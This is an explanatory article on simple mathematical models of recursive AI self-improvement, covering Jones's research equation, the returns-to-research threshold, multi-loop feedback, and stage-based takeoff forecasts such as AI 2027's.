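# Simple models of recursive AI self-improvement: how they represent staged research progress and what they say about takeoff speed

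## What takeoff models try to predict

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, with or without human involvement. AI companies now hand much of their programming and part of their research to AI, so the process has begun in at least this weak sense. Forecasters want to know whether it will accelerate AI progress, by how much and for how long. They use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and they build simplified mathematical models to estimate how long it would last.

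### What goes into a better AI system

An improvement to an AI system usually starts as an idea, such as a new way to filter training text. Someone writes the code, and the team trains small models with and without the change to see whether the difference is real and worth having. Ideas that pass this test go into a full training run, the long computation that produces the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the AI company's use of its own models, divides this work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). Each part of a project, from having the idea to judging the result, is a step, and AI can be far better at some steps than at others. According to Favaro and Clark, the remaining human advantage was mostly in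 research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and judging what their results mean.

People and AI systems both do AI research. The AI systems need computing power ("compute") to run, experiments need compute to test ideas, and the final training run needs both compute and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these inputs separately. It cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. The paper measures the output of research as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. By its figures, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

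AI could also improve the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the feedback loop in which AI improves software from those in which it improves chip design and chip manufacture. A software improvement takes effect after a new training run, which took about three months at the time, while a new chip factory takes years to build. This is one reason many takeoff models hold the supply of chips fixed and estimate the effect of software improvements alone.

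### From Good's argument to growth curves

The classic argument for a takeoff comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but that certainty is doubtful. Chalmers rebuilt the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010) and found that it rests on a "proportionality thesis": a gain in intelligence must always bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers noted that the thesis could fail if, for example, a 10 percent gain in one generation led to a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even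 an endless line of such machines would never get more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned this doubt into a research programme. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more thinking power AI developers get by putting their existing thinking power into better AI. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons arrived late, which slowed the reaction; if none had been delayed, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same ratio. The speed therefore depends on both the return and the generation time, which for AI is the time from one system to the improved system it helps build. Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate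 write its view as curves relating cumulative investment to output, and state which historical observations would rule out which curves. Yudkowsky expected the curves to favour an explosion, but thought that such work would settle a handful of yes-or-no questions and would not produce dates.

The philosopher David Thorstad later disputed the proportionality thesis, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites work in which exponential improvements in hardware gave only linear gains at chess, Go and protein folding. This is some evidence against the thesis, but it is weaker than it seems because it concerns hardware and performance at fixed tasks, whereas the thesis concerns the ability to design better systems. Whether gains are linear also depends on the scale. Chalmers had conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails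 on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. A model needs a quantity with a definite unit, and algorithmic efficiency is appealing largely because it has one.

### Four claims under one name

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for different things. In May 2026 Axios' news column *Behind the Curtain* applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research, and reported that Anthropic saw early signs of this. A month later Favaro and Clark reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses a stricter definition, a closed loop in which each generation brings a bigger gain than the last and no friction builds up. Lambert expects real progress to fall short of that. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*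 (Cunningham, 2026), which collects some thirty competing definitions and related terms, records that Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one. Two of the economists behind the paper on recursive self-improvement work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They explain in a note that they stopped using the phrase as a technical term because of this confusion.

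In its place Cunningham and colleagues define four terms, each of which carries a separate claim:

- AI helps AI research. This is a feedback loop, and nearly every technology has one.
- AI can do all of the research: it can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, autonomously and at equal cost.
- AI progress accelerates although human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. This is self-sustaining acceleration.
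- Growth is singular: it would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held for ever.

Machines already help people build better machines without fully automating the work. Engineers have designed computers on computers for decades, and at Anthropic in mid-2026, Claude wrote most of the code while people still chose the goals. Forecasters express the amount of help as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone. A multiplier of three is a large speedup, but it doesn't determine whether the multiplier will then rise to four or stay at three.

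Good overlooked the possibility that AI could fully automate research without progress accelerating. Whether progress accelerates depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and improves by 20 points a year, or 20 percent. Some years later it stands at 200, with the same staff and chips. Better AI now finds improvements faster, but the easiest improvements have already been found. The elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to efficiency combines both effects. If it equals 1, yearly improvement doubles to 40 points and growth stays at 20 percent. If it is 0.5, improvement rises only to about 28 points and growth falls to 14 percent. If it is 1.5, improvement rises to about 57 points and growth climbs to 28 percent. AI could be doing all the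 research in all three cases. According to Forethought, with an elasticity below 1, observers would see progress jump in speed when AI takes over the work and then slow down.

Many forecasters express the same threshold in terms of the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times the level of software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI supplies the research effort, and that effort grows in proportion to the level of software, progress accelerates when *r* is above one. Each doubling of cumulative effort then more than doubles the level of software, which provides enough research effort to make the next doubling faster.

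Acceleration can also be self-sustaining without full automation. A constant number of people may still take part in the research, so long as AI's growing contribution is enough to raise the growth rate. The condition about constant inputs matters when interpreting news of faster progress, because in practice inputs have been growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. An observed acceleration may therefore come from the extra chips and staff. In their rough calibration of September 2026, the feedback was strengthening but still below the self-sustaining threshold.

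Accelerating growth does not have to reach infinity, although in the simplest growth equation a constant elasticity above one produces both. Real elasticities can fall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels run at 50 percent of the possible efficiency, further improvements can at most double it. An acceleration built on such gains is a growth spurt, which ends when an easy part of the work is exhausted or a slower part becomes the limit. Even an acceleration that never ended could stay finite. If growth were 20 percent in one year, 21 in the next and 22 in the year after, and kept rising that way forever, it would never reach infinity on any date. Singular growth, which does reach infinity on a particular date, is best read as a property of an equation and a sign that the equation must stop applying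 before then. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for singular growth, while Forethought uses it for any feedback that makes progress very fast.

### Why forecasters simplify

Nobody has observed a takeoff, and AI companies publish little about the inputs to their research. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, found no public figure for the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers. A simple model needs far fewer such figures than a detailed one, and some gaps in knowledge may not matter. To test for acceleration, one needs to know how strongly research output responds to better AI, but not necessarily why. Yudkowsky argued that even when the numbers are poor, writing an argument as equations is useful because it makes hidden assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them.

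The drawback is that simple models treat different things as one. To calibrate their model, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single "research effort", and assume that past growth in mostly human effort is a guide to what AI effort will do. That assumption may be roughly right, but it could be badly wrong if AI excels at only a narrow part of the work.

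Forecasters have used three main kinds of simplified model. Some follow one smoothly growing quantity, such as the level of software, with an equation that ties its growth to research effort. Others divide progress into stages, each running between two named levels of AI capability, such as an AI that outdoes the best programmers and one that outdoes the best researchers. They estimate how long each stage would take human researchers, then use the progress multiplier to shorten that estimate. A third kind sorts research problems into tiers, grouped by difficulty or by what must be discovered first, so that AI might get through an easy tier quickly and stall at the next. Every such model contains a dependence assumption about which discoveries must come before which others. This assumption is usually explicit in the tier models, but in the smooth models it is implicit in an exponent that makes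 each improvement harder or easier than the last, by the same rule throughout.

### What takeoff speed measures

Takeoff speed refers to how long a takeoff takes, which is different from whether progress accelerates. If automation made research ten times faster, with no acceleration afterwards, progress that would have taken human researchers twenty years would take two. Most people would call that a fast takeoff. A takeoff could also be slow even though progress accelerated, if it started slowly and continued for decades.

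The length of a takeoff also depends on which milestone it is measured from. Cunningham quotes three milestones from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that could each be the starting point when applied to AI research: "adequacy", when machines can barely keep the work going without people; "parity", when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people; and "supremacy", when the work would go faster without people. Suppose AI research reaches adequacy in year zero, supremacy in year two and vastly superhuman ability in year three. Two forecasters who agree on those dates can report a three-year takeoff and a one-year takeoff if one counts from adequacy and the other from supremacy. The definition of a milestone can also change. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a "superhuman AI researcher" was one that matched the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to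 run in many copies. By that December, the definition in its successor model required thirty times the speed and thirty times as many agents. Measuring takeoff from this higher bar leaves out whatever acceleration it took to reach it.

Researchers also disagree about where a takeoff ends. Chalmers placed the end point at a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. A forecast can meet one of these tests and fail the other. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could improve at an accelerating rate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms while the broad skills that raise economic output lag behind. AI might then far exceed human researchers within months, while the economy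 sped up gradually enough for the takeoff to count as slow under Christiano's definition.

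## Models with one smoothly growing quantity

The standard smooth model of takeoff adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. The original equation relates the number of researchers to the growth of an economy's productivity. Forecasters replace productivity with algorithmic efficiency and assume that AI systems do the research.

### Jones's equation

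Applied to AI, the equation is:

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The model's behaviour depends mainly on the two exponents.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve efficiency twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

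The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a team of constant size achieves the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 1, it achieves the same absolute improvement every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes this easier to see, since it gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

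Whenever β is positive, the growth rate of efficiency falls as A rises if the research team stays the same size. To keep growth steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and *r* is 1.5, efficiency doubles 1.5 times in that period.

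Economists have good evidence that β is positive. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to maintain stable growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating the equation and cites two meta-analyses of earlier work. One found weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. The other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

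AI progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because acceleration depends on how β compares with λ.

### Letting AI do the research

Suppose that AI takes over all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. In the simplest version of the model, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Writing L = cA and substituting it into Jones's equation gives:

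growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, or equivalently if *r* exceeds 1, the growth rate rises with A, and progress accelerates with no further outside help. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down even though AI does all the work. Buying more chips raises c, which speeds up progress at every level of A but does not change the exponent. Using a different model, Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, similarly finds that more compute, money or staff can make progress faster without making it self-amplifying.

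Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the one before. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and the total time for all doublings, including the first, converges to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress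 accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

Making L proportional to A is a strong assumption because it treats a thousand mediocre researchers as equivalent to some smaller number of brilliant ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. More copies of a system add to efficiency but not to capability. Eth and Davidson's toy example counts only efficiency gains. Their full model converts a capability gain into the efficiency gain that would have raised AI's research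 output by the same amount. This keeps everything in one variable but requires a conversion rate that nobody has measured.

### Solving the accelerating case

Let ε (epsilon) stand for λ − β, let A start at 1, and let g be the growth rate at the start. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = g · A^(1+ε)

When ε is positive, its solution is:

A(t) = (1 − ε·g·t)^(−1/ε)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(ε·g), when A becomes infinite. With ε = 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 1 per year, this happens after two years. Efficiency takes seven months to double, five more to double again, and three and a half more to double a third time. It reaches 16 times its starting level after eighteen months and 400 times after about twenty-three months. Almost all of the growth falls in the last few weeks, where the equation is least believable. Toby Ord disputes this kind of singular growth in *The Dynamics of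 Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The solution also assumes that each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it.

The speed depends on λ as well as *r*. Since β equals λ/*r*, ε equals λ × (1 − 1/*r*). With *r* = 2 and λ = 1, ε is 0.5 and the blow-up comes after two years. With the same *r* and λ = 0.5, it comes after four. If λ is 1 and *r* is only 1.2, it takes six years. So two forecasters who agree on *r* can still differ by a factor of two on the time until the blow-up because they disagree about how well researchers work in parallel.

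The starting growth rate matters just as much, and it can jump when AI takes over the research, before any feedback takes effect. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guessed that a workforce of millions of AI researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two. At one doubling a month, the initial growth rate is about 8.3 per year, and with ε = 0.5 the blow-up comes in under three months.

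A fizzle from the same starting point would still begin with rapid progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, then slows markedly. If takeoff ends at a fixed level a few tens of times above the start, a model with *r* below 1 can reach it within a year. Whether *r* is above 1 matters much more for how far progress goes than for whether the first year is fast.

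### Sudden and gradual automation

In the derivation above, AI takes over the research on a single day. Earlier models had the same switch. Yudkowsky wrote one in 2008, in which computer speed rises exponentially with the thinking time of the engineers who design the chips, and the engineers then start to run on the chips themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another in the book *Superintelligence*, where the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Before the switch, all the effort comes from outside and intelligence I grows exponentially. After it, the system adds its own intelligence to the effort, so that:

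dI/dt = (c + I) · I

where c is the constant outside effort. Once I is much larger than c, this is the accelerating equation with ε = 1, and it blows up at a finite date. Yudkowsky's does too.

Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* replaces the on/off switch with the fraction of the system's intelligence that goes into improving itself. This fraction rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve as the system becomes more capable. One parameter sets the curve's steepness, from a gentle slope to a sudden jump at the level that Martin identifies with artificial general intelligence. Another sets how powerful self-improvement is when the fraction reaches 1.

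In Martin's runs of the model, progress accelerated earlier with gradual automation than with a sudden switch. In one comparison, the system reached the general-intelligence level at time 1.5 with gradual automation and only after time 2 with a sudden switch, because partial automation had already sped up the work. Martin also scaled one set of runs to an economy that doubles every 23 years, a step Martin called "irresponsible". Successive doublings then took 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year with gradual automation, compared with 23, 23 and about 1 with a sudden switch. The gradual case meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, although self-improvement ends up equally powerful in both runs.

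This result is useful for timing, but it cannot support a forecast of an explosion, because the model's assumptions already guarantee one. Bostrom's equation assumes that constant outside effort produces exponential growth, which in Jones's terms means that β is 0 and *r* is infinite. The historical record gives little reason to believe this. Computer speed grew exponentially, but so did the effort to improve it, and in Jones's equation steady exponential growth results from rising effort offsetting rising difficulty. If effort stopped rising, growth would continue at the same rate in Bostrom's model but slow in Jones's.

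### Estimating the returns to research

Under steady growth, *r* is the ratio of two growth rates, so researchers can estimate it for any field of software with historical data on efficiency and research input. The research organisation Epoch AI has done this for several fields, and Eth and Davidson build on its estimates.

For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, efficiency doubled about every nine months, and the number of researchers in the field served as the measure of input. The median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The central estimates for other fields vary widely:

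| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition (training) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson also give a much rougher estimate of *r* for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, so *r* would be about 4.

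Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers for AI. Counting gains from later refinements such as fine-tuning, as well as from better training, might double *r*. Counting new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again, which gives a best guess of between 1 and 4. But researchers also had more and more compute for experiments during the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra compute. For a world with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

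Both adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the quantity it corrects. If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of the final range, and 30 percent less time at the top. The estimate therefore doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough note, puts the chance that software feedback alone would produce acceleration at about 50 percent. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also reports ranges on both sides of 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and describes the data on inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

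Research input is hard to measure partly because it is unclear whom to count. For chess engines, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts often grow much faster in a young field because they start from a low base. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. The estimate of *r* is then 0.67 if a narrow count of researchers doubles every eight months, but 2 if a broad count doubles every two years, so the choice of count alone can move the estimate across the threshold.

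Bloom and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but the research behind it ranged from electric generators to compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add it up. They left out this case and others like it, so the published estimates come from the fields where inputs were easiest to count.

Erdil and colleagues also tried to use the data to choose the right measure of research input. A measure should at least predict progress better than a model that leaves research input out (λ = 0), but often none did. Since research effort almost certainly affects progress, this failure means that the series are too short and noisy to show how large the effect is. A forecast that depends on whether *r* is 0.9 or 1.1 needs far better data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that the simple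 model can overstate the case for a software singularity.

### Several feedback loops at once

The models so far track a single quantity, and better software helps research through only one channel. Cunningham and colleagues generalise the model to a graph in which each quantity is a node and arrows run from inputs to the quantities they affect. Each arrow has an elasticity. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum of the strengths of all the loops. Progress accelerates when this total exceeds 1.

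In the basic model of AI research, algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of new improvements directly, because past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find. It also raises the capability of AI systems, which then help find improvements. For example, a 1 percent gain in efficiency might directly raise the rate of improvement by 0.4 percent. It might also raise capability by 0.5 percent, with each 1 percent of capability raising the rate of improvement by 1.4 percent. The effect through capability is then 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Adding the direct effect of 0.4 gives a total of 1.1, and progress accelerates. If either of the two effects multiplied together were zero, the total would fall to 0.4.

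Jones's equation is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through AI labour is λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. The advantage of the graph is that it requires only the current elasticities, not the full equation linking people, AI and compute to research output.

Adding up loops works as long as only one quantity accumulates. But AI may also improve chip design, and revenue from better AI pays for more chips, so several quantities grow together and reinforce one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the condition for accelerating growth in this case. They use a table with a row and a column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage by which the row sector's rate of improvement rises when the column sector's level rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates when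 the table's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1.

An eigenvalue is easiest to understand from an example. Let software and chip design each have λ = 0.3 and β = 0.5. Each has an *r* of 0.6, so neither would accelerate alone. Now let AI labour be proportional to the level of software times the level of chips, since better chips run more AI researchers just as better software does. The table is then:

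| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of software improvement | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Rate of chip improvement | +0.3% | +0.8% |

If software and chips both get 1 percent better, the rate of improvement in each rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 percent. That factor of 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue, and because it exceeds 1, the two sectors accelerate together. When the matrix entries are less symmetrical, one looks for the mix of software and chip gains that raises the two rates of improvement in the same proportions as the gains themselves. The eigenvalue is the ratio of those rises to the gains.

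In this example, we could have added the two values of *r* instead of using the table, since 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use that shortcut. They put *r* for chip technology at about 4 after lowering the historical figures. They argue that *r* for chip production is also above 1, because doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, and the additional robots would probably improve the design as well. They estimate a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and 90 percent if chip production is included. Models that hold hardware fixed therefore make acceleration look less likely than it would be over a longer period. They may still be accurate for the first months, before new factories are running.

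In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. The date deserves little weight, as with any blow-up, but the more robust lesson is that small amounts of automation outside software can matter a great deal when the software loop is already close to the threshold.

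The same mathematics applies to competing laboratories. In a version of the model by Burtsev, improvements spread from one laboratory to another through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The whole field can then pass the threshold even if no laboratory would pass it alone. A company that measured only its own feedback could therefore conclude that acceleration was impossible while the field, including the company itself, was accelerating.

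### Changing exponents

A constant exponent means that each doubling is harder than the last by the same factor forever. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept that this cannot be true, and describe accelerating growth as always part of an S-curve. Their example is world population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, but the pattern has not continued. At the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do, *r* must be zero. Eth and Davidson argue that the first fully automated researchers will probably be well below this limit. They reason that nothing suggests humans are close to the greatest possible intelligence, and that training these systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up.

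In Burtsev's model, the course of a takeoff depends heavily on how quickly *r* falls as capability approaches its limit. The model measures capability, x, from 0 (today's level) to 1 (the limit of the current research paradigm). In the reference case, difficulty is 2/(1 − x), so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.8. Progress amplifies itself while the feedback from better AI is greater than the difficulty. If that feedback stayed at 5, amplification would stop at x = 0.6. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 for illustration, so in this case the acceleration would end between the two, partway through the takeoff. A model with constant exponents fitted to early data would miss this change and predict too fast a takeoff. It could also predict too slow a takeoff, since a new paradigm would raise the limit and could make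 the next improvements easier to find.

### Many small discoveries

Real research produces separate discoveries, which the smooth equation replaces with a continuous flow. Eth and Davidson list this as a simplifying assumption and say that real progress should come in "small-yet-incremental steps". Their separate argument for the form of the equation helps to show when the assumption is harmless.

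The argument assumes a field with many problems that people can work on independently, with difficulties spread evenly over several orders of magnitude. Researchers solve the easy ones first. Each doubling of cumulative effort then brings the same number of new solutions within reach, and each solution improves software efficiency by some percentage. If each doubling brings ten solutions and each raises efficiency by 10 percent, together they multiply efficiency by 2.6, which is 1.4 doublings, so *r* is 1.4. With five solutions per doubling of effort, *r* would be 0.7. The exponent therefore depends on how many useful ideas there are at each level of difficulty, and it stays constant only if that number is the same at every level.

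If discoveries come in this way, a smooth curve becomes a better approximation as their number rises, because chance matters less. If discoveries arrive independently and ten are expected, the actual number will typically fall between seven and thirteen. If a hundred are expected, it will typically fall between 90 and 110. Eth and Davidson also cite steady trends in other technologies to support the form of their equation. The cost of solar panels and transistors fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. This support is indirect, as they acknowledge, because those curves track production and much of the gain came from practice in manufacturing. They list the form of the equation among the places where a mistake could overturn their analysis.

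Averaging works less well when a few discoveries are very large. One idea that improves efficiency tenfold has the same effect as about twenty-four ideas that each improve it by 10 percent. The efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish rose fairly steadily from 2013 to 2024, except for a jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues allow for such discoveries by adding random jumps to the smooth equation. This gives a more realistic range of outcomes and reflects the varying size of discoveries, but not their order.

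The equation contains only the level A, so it cannot distinguish between two laboratories that reached the same level by different routes. Suppose one has made a hundred small adjustments to an old design and nearly exhausted it, while the other has found a new design and not yet adjusted it. The model predicts the same future for both, although the second probably has much faster progress ahead. A larger number of discoveries does not fix this, because the averaging argument assumes that people can pursue the problems independently. If fifty improvements all have to wait for one new design, their timing does not average out, because it depends almost entirely on when that design is found.

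## Models built from successive stages

A stage model represents progress as a sequence of AI systems with specified capabilities. For each step from one system to the next, it takes an estimate of how many years human researchers would need without AI help and divides that time by the progress multiplier. A smooth equation instead tracks the level of software without specifying what AI can do at each level.

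### Adding up the stages

Suppose stage *k* needs W_k years of human-only research and proceeds at s_k times human speed. Takeoff then lasts:

T = W_1/s_1 + W_2/s_2 + W_3/s_3 + …

The division works only if both numbers refer to the same stretch of research. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the forecaster Eli Lifland says that an AI working a million times faster than people would still make little progress if software were already close to its limit, because few improvements would remain to be found. The multiplier compares AI with people working on the same remaining problems, so W has to account for those problems getting harder.

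Later stages usually need more work because ideas get harder to find, but they also go faster because AI has improved. If each stage needs *w* times as much work as the last and goes *m* times as fast, it takes w/m times as long. With w = 3 and m = 4, a first stage of twelve months leads to stages of nine months, then just under seven, and even an endless series would take only four years. With w = 4 and m = 3, the stages take 12, 16 and 21 months, and the total grows without limit. In general, the endless sum is:

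T = (W_1/s_1) / (1 − w/m)

This is finite only if w is less than m and no stage contains a fixed delay that AI cannot shorten. A forecast with three or four stages always gives a finite answer, but comparing w with m still shows whether its stages get shorter or longer.

### Doublings as stages

The smooth model becomes a stage model if each stage is one doubling of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* integrates Jones's equation and shows that A^β grows with cumulative research. If λ is 1, then β is 1/r, so doubling the level of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much cumulative research. The work per stage then grows by a factor of w = 2^(1/r). Twice the software runs twice as many AI researchers, so m = 2. Each doubling takes w/m = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, and w is less than m exactly when *r* is above 1.

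The table shows how this plays out if the first doubling takes three months. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12 months | 160 months |
| 1 | 1 | 9 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 8 months | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 7 months | 10 months |

Across the whole range, three doublings (an eightfold improvement) take between seven months and a year, while ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take between ten months and thirteen years. A smaller λ brings the ratio of successive doubling times closer to 1. With λ = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 1.16 times as long as the last at *r* = 0.7 and 0.84 times as long at *r* = 2.

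### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Named milestones do not come at equal distances, so someone has to judge how far apart they are. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, made the best-known attempt. They defined four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding involved in AI research at least as well as the company's best coder. Using 5 percent of its compute, the company could run thirty such agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as that best coder.
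- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher at the company than that person is above the median one. The gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so if the best researcher is worth five median ones, this system is worth 25 of the best.
- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

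The full definitions already included the thirtyfold requirements in April 2025, but the scenario's shorter wording left them out.

The forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a date its authors have since moved back, and that the supply of chips stays fixed from then on. Its central estimates are:

| Stage | Human-only years (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Median calendar time |
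|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The work grows about fivefold from each stage to the next, while the starting multiplier grows fivefold and then tenfold. So w and m are nearly equal at first, and then m is larger. At their starting speeds, the three stages would take 0.8, 0.76 and 0.38 years. The multipliers also rise within each stage, which roughly halves these times, so more than a century of human research takes about a year.

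The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, thirteen months after the superhuman coder, and the 80 percent interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The median times in the table add up to only about nine months. The median total is longer because the distributions have long tails. Any stage may run well past its median, and the last two could go on for many years.

### How Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the human-only years

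The human-only years are the forecaster's estimate of how long a company's staff would need to build a superhuman researcher if they had already built a superhuman coder but could not use it for research. The estimate assumes that the company's staff and chips stay the same and that it uses no more compute to train a system than it used to train the coder.

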